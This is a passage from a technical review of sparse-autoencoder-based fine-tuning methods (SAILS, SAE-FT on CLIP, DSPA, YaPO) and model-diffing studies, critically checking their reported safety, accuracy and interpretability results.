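| LoRA with SAE start | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 0.366 | 0.404 | 0.670 |
| Developer's instruction-tuned model | 94.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 0.495 | 0.570 | 0.685 |

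Every safety rate in the table is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests 500 test answers per model. If so, the 9B model gave 2 unsafe answers with the SAE start and 38 with ordinary LoRA, a gap too large to be chance. The SAE start also did better on HEx-PHI, a set of 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, where the 9B model's average harm score was 1.01, compared with 1.54 for LoRA. GCG, an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to a request, succeeded 13.1 per cent of the time with the SAE start and 20.3 per cent with LoRA.

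The LoRA baseline may be weak, though. A system prompt telling the untuned 9B model to be helpful, harmless and honest produced 94.2 per cent safe answers, more than LoRA or full fine-tuning achieved with thousands of training examples.

An answer can also be safe without making sense. When asked how to smuggle drugs across a border, a model tuned with SAILS begins "Who is your favorite superhero?" and then says it doesn't understand. Wang and colleagues classify such answers as deflection or requests for clarification, and take them as a sign that the subspace encodes refusal. But a model whose language had partly broken down could produce the same answers. All three safety tests use harmful requests, so a model that deflected every question would score well on them.

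The capability scores should detect this kind of damage, but Gemma's are hard to trust. Guessing on the five benchmarks would average about 0.35, so the 2B model's 0.366 is barely better than chance, and Wang and colleagues give the same score as 0.400 elsewhere. The untuned 9B model also scores lower than the untuned 2B model, which suggests a fault in the evaluation. Llama's scores are more believable. There, LoRA started from SAE directions scored slightly higher than ordinary LoRA and close to the untuned model, although Wang and colleagues caution that the untuned scores aren't directly comparable.

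### Whether the features deserve the credit

Besides setting the directions of $B$'s columns, SAILS makes them start perpendicular and at a fixed nonzero size, which affects how quickly $A$ and $B$ learn. The natural control is to fill $B$ with 16 random perpendicular vectors at the same scale, but Wang and colleagues report no such run. Their ablations vary the layers, the SAE's width, the rank and the penalty, and they compare the SAE initialization only with LoRA's usual one.

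*TaRA* (2026) lists earlier methods that choose LoRA's starting matrices without an SAE, deriving them from the pre-trained weights, from weights combined with statistics of the data, or from the gradients of a single forward and backward pass. All of them consistently improve on LoRA's usual start. A higher safety score is therefore weak evidence for the value of SAE features unless the comparison includes one of these methods.

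The layer ablation gives some reason to think the features matter less than Wang and colleagues suppose. Initializations built from layers 5 and 15 both gave 95.4 per cent safe answers, with harm scores of 1.27 and 1.22, compared with 87.6 per cent and 1.56 for LoRA. Yet the researchers found that SAE activations in the 2B model barely separate safe from unsafe examples in layers 0 to 6, and separate them almost completely in layers 15 to 23. Most of the improvement therefore seems not to depend on how well the latents separate safe answers from unsafe ones, and random vectors might provide much of it too.

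In the rank ablation, the harm score fell from 1.58 at rank 1 to 1.17 at rank 16. Wang and colleagues consider this consistent with their theorem, since one vector can't cover the safety subspace. But a higher rank also gives the adapter more parameters, and they don't show how much ordinary LoRA improves over the same ranks.

A wider SAE did slightly worse. With 65,000 latents instead of 16,000, the 2B model's share of safe answers fell from 96.8 to 94.6 per cent and its harm score rose from 1.17 to 1.25. Wang and colleagues suggest that the wider SAE splits concepts across several related latents. This could matter because PCA includes each of those latents, so a concept split across many of them has more influence on the leading components. But the difference in safe answers is about 11 in 500, from a single run with each SAE, so it may also be due to chance.

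To check the selected latents, Wang and colleagues gave their Neuronpedia labels to a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B. It classified about 35 per cent of them as related to safety, compared with under 5 per cent of randomly chosen latents. The selection clearly favours safety-related latents, but nearly two thirds of the latents that go into $B$ have no evident connection to safety.

These percentages also can't apply to the top 30 per cent of all latents. If 35 per cent of that group were related to safety, at least 10.5 per cent of the whole dictionary would be too, and a random sample would show it. Either the check covered a much smaller group, or the 30 per cent setting means something else. The five labels that Wang and colleagues print as examples, such as "Data privacy and user consent", come from layers 1, 4, 12, 16 and 18, none of which they chose for any of the three models.

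Some of the unrelated labels may be poor. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports that SAE features have a surprisingly strong causal effect on a model's predictions when their labels come from a different method than Neuronpedia's. Latents with unrelated labels might therefore still be useful for safety training, but a reader couldn't tell why from the labels.

For more direct evidence, Wang and colleagues multiplied the activations of the top 50 safety latents at layer 15 of the untuned 2B model by a constant. A multiplier of 2.5 reduced the toxicity of answers to harmful prompts from 0.42 to 0.28, and multipliers below 1 raised it. So these latents affect the output. Scaling 50 random latents would show how much of the fall comes from merely disturbing the model. The test covers individual latents but not the 16 mixtures in $B$, before or after training.

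### Matrices that do not write to the stream

A decoder direction describes a change to the residual stream, so it makes sense as a column of $B$ only if the adapted matrix writes to the stream. In an attention layer, the output matrix does, but the query, key and value matrices write to internal spaces whose coordinates don't correspond to the stream's. Wang and colleagues say in one description that they adapted all four matrices, but their table of settings lists only the output matrix.

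The directions have the wrong number of coordinates for most of these matrices. In Gemma 2 2B, they have 2,304 coordinates, but the query matrix has 2,048 outputs and the key and value matrices have 1,024 each. In Llama 3.1 8B, the queries and the residual stream both have 4,096 coordinates, so copying the directions into the query adapter would run without an error, but the directions would have no meaning there.

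The number of trained parameters suggests that all four matrices got an adapter. A rank-16 LoRA on only the output matrix, in the four layers chosen for the 2B model, has about 279,000 parameters, or 0.01 per cent of the model. On all four matrices in all 26 layers, it has about 6.4 million, or 0.24 per cent, which is the share that Wang and colleagues report. The same calculation for the 9B model gives 0.19 per cent, which also matches their figure. Perhaps they used SAE directions only in the chosen layers and the ordinary LoRA initialization everywhere else. If so, at most 4 of the 2B model's 104 $B$ matrices began with columns that SAE features could explain.

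Query, key and value matrices take their input from the residual stream, so the natural place for feature directions in their adapters is $A$. If a direction $d_i$ is a row of $A$, the adapter's output depends on how strongly its input points along $d_i$. For the value matrix $W_V$, another option is to make $W_V d_i$, the matrix's output for that direction, a column of $B$. Either choice would keep the adapter connected to the feature's label.

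Even the output matrix is an imperfect match in Gemma 2. Unlike Llama, Gemma 2 normalises each attention layer's output and multiplies every coordinate by its own learned factor before adding the result to the residual stream. A column of $B$ that starts as $u_1$ therefore reaches the stream pointing in a somewhat different direction.

### How far B turns in training

Plain LoRA training updates $B$ along with $A$, so $B$ can move away from its starting directions. Wang and colleagues measured how far the span of its columns moved, using the 16 principal angles between the old subspace and the new one. The smallest is the angle between the two closest directions, one from each subspace. The next is the angle between the closest pair perpendicular to those, and so on. The angles are all zero if the subspace has not moved and all 90 degrees if the new subspace is perpendicular to the old one.

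| | Average angle without penalty | Average angle with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.76° | 10.19° |
| Gemma 2 9B | 53.67° | 13.42° |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.15° | 11.04° |

A vector at 41 degrees to a subspace has about 57 per cent of its squared length inside it, and a vector at 54 degrees has only 35 per cent. In the 9B model, roughly two thirds of the squared length of a typical direction in the trained $B$ therefore lies outside the space that the SAE features defined, so explaining this adapter by the labels of its starting features would leave out most of it. The trained directions are still much closer to the starting space than chance would predict, since two random 16-dimensional subspaces of the stream would be about 86 degrees apart.

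The directions also turned by different amounts. Wang and colleagues give a total distance for each model as well as the average angle. If that distance is the usual one, the square root of the sum of the squared angles, then the 2B model's 16 angles have a standard deviation of about 23 degrees. Probably some directions stayed close to where they started and others turned by 60 degrees or more.

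Wang and colleagues call the movement "beneficial refinement", though they concede that it limits how strictly one can interpret the final directions. Their main results all come from adapters trained without the penalty. The 99.6 per cent safety rate therefore comes from the adapter whose directions moved furthest from their original features, so the claim of built-in interpretability is weakest for that adapter.

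The penalty is supposed to prevent the turn. It adds to the training loss a multiple of

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sub}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{T}|}\sum_{\ell \in \mathcal{T}} \bigl\|P_{\text{orth}}^{(\ell)}\, h_\ell\bigr\|_2^2,$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the set of chosen layers, $h_\ell$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$, and $P_{\text{orth}}$ keeps only the part of it outside the safety subspace. On the 2B model, adding the penalty to the SAE start raised the harm score from 1.17 to 1.24 and lowered the share of safe answers from 96.8 to 95.2 per cent. With 500 answers, that is a difference of 8, which could easily be chance. Anyone who wanted a readable adapter would accept such a cost, provided that the penalty really keeps $B$ in place.

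As written, the penalty shouldn't keep $B$ in the safety subspace, because it applies to the hidden state rather than to $B$. Nearly all of the hidden state lies outside a 16-dimensional subspace, since it also carries the rest of the model's information about the text. To shrink that part, the adapter has to write outside the subspace. Suppose the hidden state is $(1, 3)$ and the safety subspace is the first coordinate. An adapter with $B = (1, 0)$ adds $(1, 0)$ to the hidden state, and the penalty is $3^2 = 9$. Changing $B$ to $(1, -1)$ lowers the penalty to $2^2 = 4$ but turns $B$ 45 degrees away from the subspace. Perhaps the code penalises something other than the printed formula. Penalising $P_{\text{orth}}B$ would do what Wang and colleagues intend.

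The reported angles are also odd. In all three models, the angle with the penalty is exactly a quarter of the angle without it, to the last digit given, and the same ratio holds for the total distances. Wang and colleagues describe the ratio as about a quarter, but separate training runs on three models are very unlikely to agree so closely. The figures with the penalty look more like estimates than measurements, and they need independent replication before anyone relies on them.

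Principal angles also give every direction in $B$ equal weight, although $A$ may send most of the update through only a few. If $U$ is the matrix with columns $u_1, \ldots, u_{16}$, a more useful number is the share of the update that stays in the original subspace:

$$\frac{\|U U^\top B A\|_F^2}{\|B A\|_F^2}$$

A value of 0.95 would mean that the starting subspace contains nearly everything the adapter can write, even if a rarely used column had rotated far from its starting direction.

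Freezing $B$ would avoid the problem altogether. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) describes LoRA-SB, which keeps the starting $A_0$ and $B_0$ fixed and trains only a small matrix $D$ between them, so the adapter adds $B_0 D A_0 x$. At rank 16, $D$ has 256 entries. If the columns of $B_0$ were 16 individual decoder directions instead of principal components, and the adapted matrix wrote directly to the stream, the adapter's output at each token would be

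$$B_0 D A_0 x = \sum_{j=1}^{16} (D A_0 x)_j\, d_j,$$

which is a list of 16 numbers, each attached to one labelled feature. The price might be high. Wang and colleagues chose to work on $B$ because earlier research had found that it contributes more than $A$ to what a LoRA learns, and a frozen $B$ can't learn anything. Training such an adapter on the same red-team data would show how much of the safety gain depends on letting $B$ move.

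## Using features to restrict fine-tuning or to replace it

SAE directions shape a LoRA only at the start of training, and the adapter can then move away from them. A stricter option is to use the SAE throughout training to penalise changes that introduce new features. *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) adds feature-level constraints to preference training, and may be the first method of this kind. Morelli, Uselis and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models*, apply the idea to image classification and call their method SAE-FT.

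### A penalty on new features

CLIP has one network that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. It can classify an image without further training by comparing the image's vector with those of phrases such as "a photo of a schooner". Fine-tuning the image network on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, raises accuracy on ImageNet but tends to lower it on unusual images, such as sketches. SAE-FT is meant to prevent that loss of accuracy.

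Morelli and colleagues first train a TopK SAE on the original network's image vectors. For the smaller CLIP model, it has 2,048 latents, of which 16 are active on each image. They freeze it, then run every training image through both the original network and the one in training. Call the original's vector and latents $x^0$ and $f^0$, the tuned network's $x$ and $f$, and the differences $\Delta x$ and $\Delta f$. With $p$ latents in all, the loss is

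$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda\Bigl(\lambda_{\text{resid}}\,\|\Delta x - W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta f\|_2^2 + \frac{\lambda_{\text{add}}}{p}\sum_{i:\,f^0_i = 0}|f_i|\Bigr).$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss. Morelli and colleagues say that the squared term keeps changes within the span of the decoder directions. But 2,048 directions in a space of 512 dimensions probably span all of it, which would leave nothing outside to penalise. Rearranging the term gives a better account of what it does:

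$$\Delta x - W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta f = (x - \hat{x}) - (x^0 - \hat{x}^0)$$

The right-hand side is the change in reconstruction error, so the term discourages the network from changing whatever the SAE could not describe. In an adapter, error add-back guarantees that this part stays unchanged. The term is also more targeted than the subspace penalty in the LoRA experiments, because it applies only to what training has changed.

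The sum covers latents that were off for the same image in the original network, so the penalty for a new feature grows with the feature's strength. Strengthening or weakening a feature that was already active adds no penalty. Morelli and colleagues describe this as a penalty on removing features too, but it penalizes removal only indirectly. A TopK SAE always has 16 active features, so when one drops out, another replaces it and is penalized.

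That sum can be tiny. Suppose an SAE has four latents, two of them active, and training changes their values from $(3, 1, 0, 0)$ to $(5, 0, 0.2, 0)$. The sum is 0.2, the value of the newly active third latent. It would still be 0.2 if the second latent, which training turned off, had started at 2.9 instead of 1.

| | ImageNet accuracy, % | Average accuracy on four ImageNet variants, % | iWildCam, shifted test data (F1) |
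|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 68.3 | 59.5 | 11.0 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3 | 59.1 | 35.6 |
| WiSE-FT | 81.7 | 64.4 | 33.1 |
| StarFT | 82.9 | 64.4 | 37.1 |
| Penalty on $\lVert\Delta x\rVert_2^2$ | 82.8 | 64.5 | 34.7 |
| SAE-FT | 82.9 | 64.6 | 38.1 |

One of the four variants contains artistic renditions, another contains sketches, a third contains photographs that classifiers often get wrong, and the fourth is a newly collected test set. Morelli and colleagues trained separate models on iWildCam, a wildlife dataset. WiSE-FT averages the weights of the original and fine-tuned networks. StarFT also trains the text network, using text from a language model.

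The most informative comparison is with the penalty on $\|\Delta x\|_2^2$, which needs no SAE. This baseline scores within 0.1 points of SAE-FT on ImageNet and its variants, and both methods average 87.8 per cent on four other image datasets. Morelli and colleagues call SAE-FT's gains over the baseline marginal. The only sizeable gap is on iWildCam, where SAE-FT scored 38.1, with a standard deviation of 1.6 over three runs, and the baseline scored 34.7.

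SAE-FT is also sensitive to the choice of SAE. With 32 active latents instead of 16, average accuracy on the variants falls to 60.7 per cent. Three other configurations reach 62.2 to 62.4 per cent, and all four score below the simple penalty. Morelli and colleagues did not retune the penalty weights for these SAEs, so retuning may recover some of the lost accuracy, but accuracy alone gives little reason to include an SAE.

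### The pirate ship and the schooner

The case for SAE-FT therefore rests on interpretability. After ordinary fine-tuning, the original SAE is useless for describing the image vectors. Its squared error is 1.28 times their variance, which is worse than guessing the average vector every time. After SAE-FT the ratio is 0.25, close to the original network's 0.22, so the same latents can describe the network before and after training. The simple penalty also achieves this, with a ratio of 0.23.

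SAE-FT preserves more of the original network's active features than the simple penalty does, with an overlap of 0.78 compared with 0.67. Depending on how Morelli and colleagues calculate overlap, 0.78 means that two to four of an image's 16 active features are new, so the restriction is only partial. SAE-FT also concentrates activity on fewer features. The entropy of the active features falls from 2.63 to 2.36, which, in natural logarithms, is like going from about 14 equally strong features to between 10 and 11.

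Morelli and colleagues illustrate this with a picture of a pirate ship that the original CLIP labels a schooner. In the original network, feature 595, associated with schooners, is the most active, and feature 1898, associated with pirate ships, is second. SAE-FT reverses their order, and the model then labels the picture correctly. The schooner feature remains active, which seems right, since the ship does look like a schooner.

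This is an appealing explanation, and an unusually easy one to check. The SAE describes the last vector before a linear classifier, so no later layers complicate a feature's effect. If $w_{\text{pirate}}$ and $w_{\text{schooner}}$ are the classifier's weights for the two classes, latent $i$ contributes exactly

$$f_i\,(w_{\text{pirate}} - w_{\text{schooner}})\cdot d_i$$

to the gap between their scores. Morelli and colleagues don't report this calculation. They do find that active features point more towards the correct class after training, with an average cosine similarity of 0.086 against 0.058 before. That measure ignores rival classes, though, and a general "sailing ship" feature would point towards both.

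Training also changes the classifier's weights, which the SAE doesn't describe, and some corrected answers may come from those changes. Running the tuned image network with the original classifier, and the original image network with the tuned classifier, would separate the two effects.

Researchers have used a feature penalty to suppress unwanted language switching, in which a multilingual model slips into a language nobody asked for. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) points out that ordinary fine-tuning gives no explicit signal against this. *SASFT* (2025) describes a method that finds features specific to a language and adds a loss that keeps them near a previously estimated average. In twelve comparisons, the method reduced unwanted switching by 43 to 100 per cent. Using zero as the target instead usually worked less well and in one case increased switching by 58 per cent. The method changed the behaviour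 that the features' labels suggested it would, which is better evidence for a label than a changed ranking on one picture.

### DSPA: a table of rules without training

*DSPA* uses preference pairs to compute a table that links two SAEs, one at an early or middle layer to describe the prompt and one at a later layer to change the answer. It does not change the language model's weights.

For each prompt, Wedgwood and colleagues measure the share of tokens on which each prompt feature is active. A feature's gate $g_i$ is 1 if that share reaches a chosen percentile of the feature's values over all prompts, and 0 otherwise. For each answer feature $j$, they take the share of tokens on which it is active in the chosen answer and subtract its share in the rejected one. Calling this difference $\delta_j$, the table entry is an average over $N$ pairs:

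$$A_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} g_i(q_k)\,\delta_{j,k}$$

Suppose there are four pairs, and the gate for recipe requests is open in two of them. In those two, the share of tokens on which an apology feature is active is 10 and 6 percentage points lower in the chosen answer than in the rejected one. The entry is $(-0.10 - 0.06)/4 = -0.04$. The feature's activity in the other two pairs does not affect it.

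For each new prompt, DSPA takes the 32 prompt features active on the largest share of the prompt's tokens, adds up their rows, and picks the 16 answer features with the lowest totals. At each token the model writes, DSPA finds the largest feature activation and subtracts a fifth of it from any of the 16 features that are active, stopping at zero. If the largest activation is 40 and the apology feature is at 5, DSPA subtracts 8 and the apology feature goes to zero. DSPA can also raise features with high totals, but raising alone worked poorly, so the main experiments use only suppression.

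As described, the gate fails for rare features. If a recipe feature is zero on 95 per cent of prompts and the gate uses the 90th percentile, the threshold is zero and every prompt meets it. The feature's row is then the average over the whole dataset and has no connection to recipes. The method would therefore lose the rules for particular topics, which readers would most like to see. The code may treat zeros differently.

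The rules do seem to vary little. The table has more than half a million entries even after the small ones are removed, yet every feature that DSPA suppressed in the 9B Gemma model on the opening questions of MT-Bench came from a single list of 50. The fixed-set baseline's poor results don't clearly show that choosing features by prompt matters, because that baseline used a strength setting of 0.5 and DSPA used 0.2. A fairer comparison would suppress the 16 most commonly chosen features on every prompt, with DSPA's token rule and strength.

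A row is also hard to interpret alone, because prompt features occur together. If most recipe requests are also commands, the recipe row and the command row will reflect much of the same preference. Wedgwood and colleagues derive a correction for this overlap, but applying it slightly lowered their scores.

They tested DSPA on two Gemma 2 models and Qwen3-8B, all first fine-tuned on human conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness:

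| | MT-Bench, untuned | MT-Bench, DPO | MT-Bench, DSPA | AlpacaEval, untuned | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, DSPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.91 | 4.36 | 4.39 | 17.54 | 15.82 | 19.30 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.39 | 5.05 | 5.02 | 21.12 | 17.39 | 20.00 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.12 | 5.52 | 4.86 | 13.47 | 24.60 | 17.83 |

"Untuned" here means before any preference training. DSPA matches DPO on MT-Bench for Gemma but falls well behind it for Qwen. The Gemma comparison may make DSPA look better than it is, since DPO lowered both AlpacaEval scores and Wedgwood and colleagues did little to tune DPO. For the 2B model, using a direction in raw activations, without an SAE, also came close on MT-Bench, with a score of 4.32.

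With only 250 preference pairs, DSPA still raised the 9B model's score to 4.82 and Qwen's to 4.69, ahead of DPO and of RAHF, a two-stage training method. RAHF did best on AlpacaEval for all three models. The 2B model scored 3.95 with 250 pairs, so it had already lost most of its gain over the untuned model's 3.91, and cutting the data to 100 pairs barely changed its score. DSPA's savings in compute are clearer. On one H200 processor, building the 9B model's table took 46 minutes, while training with RAHF took 8 hours and 50 minutes.

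DSPA's log records which features it changed at each token. When asked for a travel blog post about Hawaii, the untuned model first describes how it would write one, while the model with DSPA starts drafting. At that point, DSPA was suppressing feature 6345, labelled "Polite opening phrases that frame what follows". Wedgwood and colleagues picked such examples by hand and say the examples don't establish what caused the difference.

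The overall audit complicates the link with FSRL's style result, because DSPA's "style" consists mostly of hedges and opening phrases, whereas Ferrao and colleagues emphasised formatting. Of the 50 features that DSPA is most likely to suppress, a language model classified 34 as managing the conversation and only one as structural, compared with 15 and 6 in a random sample.

The labels also do not show which features the preference data favoured. The list to suppress includes conversational openings that introduce a question or new topic, and the list to raise includes introductory phrases that open a new question or topic. A feature's label can change when the SAE changes. Feature 10776 is about illegal or harmful activities in the SAE that Wedgwood and colleagues fine-tuned, but about hedging and confusion in the public SAE they started from.

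### YaPO: one trained offset per latent

Bounhar, Elbadry and colleagues (2026), in *YaPO*, return to training but learn only a vector $v$ with one offset for each SAE latent. The edited latents are $f' = \text{ReLU}(f + s\lambda v)$, with error add-back, where $\lambda$ sets the strength and $s$ is 1 or $-1$. The model and the SAE stay frozen. If $\pi_{s}$ is the model with the offsets applied and $\pi$ the model without them, the loss is

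$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(s\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_{s}(y_w|q)}{\pi(y_w|q)} - \log\frac{\pi_{s}(y_l|q)}{\pi(y_l|q)}\right]\right).$$

The printed formula lacks the minus sign. Training picks $s$ at random, so it trains $v$ to favour the chosen answer and $-v$ to favour the rejected one. Bounhar and colleagues call the method reference-free, but the unsteered model has the same role as the reference copy in DPO.

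Because of the ReLU, adding and subtracting the same offset don't always have opposite effects. For example, with $f = (0, 2)$, $\lambda = 1$ and $v = (0.5, -0.5)$, adding $v$ gives $(0.5, 1.5)$ and changes both latents, while subtracting it gives $(0, 2.5)$ and changes only the second. A positive offset activates its latent at every token, whatever the text is about.

Bounhar and colleagues call the vectors sparse, but the loss has no term that pushes offsets to zero. Offsets start at zero, and at that value standard software passes no gradient to a latent that is off. Latents that never fire on the training text should therefore keep a zero offset, but thousands of others could still have non-zero offsets. Bounhar and colleagues do not report how many do.

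The training questions are about everyday life in 15 countries or regions, such as which desserts families serve after lunch. Some name the country, while in others the model has to infer it from the dialect. The table gives results for Gemma 2 2B with both kinds mixed. BiPO uses the same kind of loss to train a vector directly in the residual stream.

| | Multiple choice, %: untuned | BiPO | YaPO | Written answers, out of 10: untuned | BiPO | YaPO |
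|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 35.7 | 39.0 | 50.4 | 6.55 | 6.89 | 6.39 |
| Spanish | 24.8 | 29.2 | 39.3 | 5.57 | 5.89 | 5.85 |
| Portuguese | 24.1 | 28.9 | 41.7 | 5.49 | 5.87 | 5.62 |
| Arabic | 19.3 | 22.5 | 25.0 | 3.00 | 3.10 | 3.27 |
| Hindi | 31.0 | 32.3 | 56.8 | 4.24 | 4.46 | 5.21 |

YaPO is clearly better at multiple choice, but BiPO does better on written answers in three of the five languages. Bounhar and colleagues tested the 9B model only in Arabic and did not tune the strength of YaPO or BiPO for it. On that model, BiPO did best at multiple choice (26.5 per cent, against 25.6 for YaPO), and a vector made by averaging SAE latents, with no training, did best on written answers (5.94, against 5.67).

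YaPO's loss fell below 0.1 in under 150 steps, while BiPO's was still above 0.3 after 600. Bounhar and colleagues attribute this to disentangled features producing cleaner gradients. Adam may be a simpler explanation, since the size of its steps hardly depends on the size of the gradient. If all 65,536 of YaPO's offsets move by one learning rate per step along unrelated unit-length directions, the edit to the residual stream grows about five times as fast as when BiPO moves its 2,304 coordinates. Repeating the run with random decoder directions, or giving BiPO a higher learning rate, would show how much the features contribute.

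YaPO is also relevant to Ferrao and colleagues' untested claim that even a trained fixed vector couldn't do what FSRL does. A fixed vector of feature offsets can learn a great deal, at least on narrower data. Steering with it also left general knowledge intact. The 2B model scored 57.6 per cent on MMLU without steering and at least 57.0 with it. The unsteered score is further evidence that FSRL's MMLU evaluation was faulty.

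### What a reader gets, and which readings anyone tested

| | What a reader can inspect | What remains unexplained | Test by intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE-FT | features active before and after training, image by image | how the changed weights produce them | none on individual features |
| DSPA | scores linking prompt features to answer features, and a log of edits | what many of the features do to the text | suppressing one feature at a time |
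| YaPO | one learned offset per latent | which offsets matter, and why | only the whole vector |

SAE-FT lets training change only the 16 features that were active on a given image, so the permitted features vary from image to image, and a reader has to run the tuned network to learn what happens on a new one. With DSPA, a reader can work out from the prompt alone which 16 features it will suppress. YaPO has the shortest rule, but Bounhar and colleagues don't report the labels of the features with the largest offsets, so readers can't check their claim of interpretability. Comparing the vectors for Egypt and Morocco would be an obvious first step, since offsets they share can't explain how the model tells the two countries apart.

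Only *DSPA* tests individual features. Wedgwood and colleagues suppressed one latent at a time in the 9B model and scored the answers on eight style scales, such as concise to wordy. Suppressing feature 3491, labelled "Common everyday words and short phrases spanning many unrelated topics", caused the largest shift. It made answers noticeably more structured, an effect the label doesn't suggest. DSPA may therefore change formatting considerably even though it hardly touches features labelled as structure.

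The direction of some effects is unclear because two of the paper's statements are hard to reconcile. Under the results table's sign convention, suppressing any of the five most influential latents makes answers less direct and adds caveats. Elsewhere, the paper cites the same experiments as linking the most edited features to directness and fewer caveats, consistent with DSPA's effect on the text.

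Wedgwood and colleagues still found some use for the measurements. They chose latents by their measured effects to suit imaginary users with particular tastes, then tested them on new prompts. Suppressing the best five latents raised the average score from 2.400 to 2.539. Telling the model what the user liked raised it slightly more, to 2.573. They did not try choosing latents by label, which would have shown whether labels alone are enough to predict what an edit will do.

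## Reading an ordinary fine-tuned model with sparse autoencoders

Feature adapters and feature penalties restrict training so that a person can interpret the result. The main alternative is to fine-tune the model in the usual way and then work out what changed inside it. Researchers call this second step model diffing.

The best argument for this approach is that interpretation doesn't reduce the model's performance, because training can use every layer and any direction. Researchers study the same model that people will use, and they may find features that the original model lacked. Restricting training to SAE features can reduce performance sharply. In the experiments of Ferrao and colleagues, the fully tuned 9B model solved 77.78 per cent of the GSM8K problems, while the one with the feature adapter solved none. But unrestricted training can also fail. Their fully tuned 2B model solved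 only 4.40 per cent, even fewer than with the adapter. That run involved no SAE, so entangled features can't explain the drop, and the training setup may well have caused part of the drop with the adapter too.

Reading a model after fine-tuning relies on the available SAEs, which were trained on the original model. If fine-tuning changes activations in ways these SAEs can't represent, the list of changed features may be wrong or incomplete.

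### Whether a LoRA writes outside the dictionary

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) tested this on Gemma 2 9B. The study trained LoRAs of rank 4, 8, 16 and 32 on the attention matrices, using 10,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of instructions and answers. At six layers, it subtracted the original model's residual vector from the tuned model's on the same text, and trained a new SAE with 16,384 latents on the differences. It then compared the new SAE's decoder directions with those of the same layer's Gemma Scope SAE, which also has 16,384 latents.

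For each new direction, Prasanth K found the most similar old one. The cosine similarity of these pairs averaged about 0.071, where 1 would mean the same direction, and only two or three latents per SAE scored above 0.7. The study also compared the subspaces spanned by the 256 leading directions of each dictionary and found an average principal angle of 73.7 degrees.

Prasanth K gives the chance level for the cosine as about zero, which is right for a single pair of random directions. But the cosine reported for each new direction is the largest of 16,384 comparisons, so its chance level is higher. In 3,584 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{3584} \approx 0.017$, and the largest of 16,384 is usually about four standard deviations above zero, or about 0.07.

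| | Measured | Expected for random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Best cosine similarity, median | 0.066–0.067 | 0.066 |
| Best cosine similarity, mean | 0.070–0.071 | 0.066 |
| Average principal angle, 256 directions | 73.7° | about 77° |

So the typical new direction matches the old dictionary no better than a random vector would. The LoRA may write in directions that the dictionary lacks, but the result could also come from latents that never fired. An SAE's directions start out random, and a latent that never fires keeps its initial direction. Prasanth K trained each SAE on about a million vectors, where Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion, and the statistics cover all 16,384 latents. If most of them never fired, the median would be at chance level whatever the LoRA had done. Repeating the comparison with only the active latents would test this. Prasanth K points out another missing control,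 which is to train two SAEs on the original model and see how well they match each other.

The reconstruction results look stronger at first. When the Gemma Scope SAEs reconstructed the differences, their errors were 1.13 to 2.46 times as long as the differences themselves, so outputting zero would have been more accurate. The new SAEs' errors were 0.34 to 0.65 times as long.

However, the Gemma Scope SAEs were trained to reconstruct whole activations, which are very different inputs from the difference between two activations. Suppose an SAE has one latent, which copies its input if the input is above 1 and is otherwise zero. Fine-tuning raises an activation from 5 to 5.5. The SAE reconstructs both values perfectly, so subtracting its outputs gives the correct change of 0.5. If the SAE is given only the 0.5, it outputs zero. A real SAE also adds a bias meant for whole activations. The relative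 errors were largest at layer 5, where the differences were smallest, which is consistent with the bias accounting for much of the error.

A fairer test would encode the original and tuned activations separately and subtract one reconstruction from the other. The unexplained part of the change is then $\Delta x - W_{\text{dec}}\,\Delta f$, which SAE-FT also penalises. A dictionary this large can express almost any change, so the important question is whether a few features suffice. Morelli and colleagues' work on CLIP has better evidence of a misfit, because the original SAE reconstructed ordinarily fine-tuned activations less accurately than their average would have.

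Prasanth K also used centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1, to measure how similarly the original activations and the differences group the same tokens. The score was about 0.05 at layer 18 but nearly 0.7 at layer 38. Rotating either set of vectors doesn't change the score, so it can't show whether two sets of directions match.

The study treats each difference as the LoRA's own output, $BAx$. At layer 22, however, the difference also includes the frozen layers' responses to everything the LoRA changed earlier. Prasanth K warns that safety audits with existing SAEs may miss what a LoRA has learned. That may be true, but these tuned models showed no visible change in behaviour that an audit could have missed, since they gave the same answers as the original on test prompts.

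### How activations can stay close while latents diverge

Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, updated all the weights of Gemma 3 1B, separately for each of four tasks, and encoded the activations before and after with the same SAEs. By one measure hardly anything happened, and by another a great deal did. At layer 22, with an SAE of 262,144 latents, the average cosine similarities were:

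| Training task | Activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School maths problems | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Responding to harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.976 | 0.873 |

These results are compatible because two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.96 are still 16 degrees apart, and the part of the new vector perpendicular to the old one is 28 per cent of the new vector's length. Activations can also share a large component that doesn't depend on the current text. Suppose an activation changes from $(10, 2, 0)$ to $(10, 0, 2)$. The cosine similarity is $100/104 \approx 0.96$. If an SAE treats the 10 as a constant bias and has one latent for each of the other coordinates, its latent activations change from $(2, 0)$ to $(0, 2)$, which have a cosine similarity of zero.

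Thresholds add to the effect, because a latent that needs a value of 1 to fire turns off completely when its value drops from 1.05 to 0.95. A wide SAE may also contain several latents with nearly the same direction, so a slight turn of the activation can switch from one to another without much change in meaning. Comparing latents can therefore exaggerate a change, although comparing raw activations can hide it. Adding random noise to the original activations, matched in size to the change from fine-tuning, would show how much of the fall in similarity is specific to fine-tuning.

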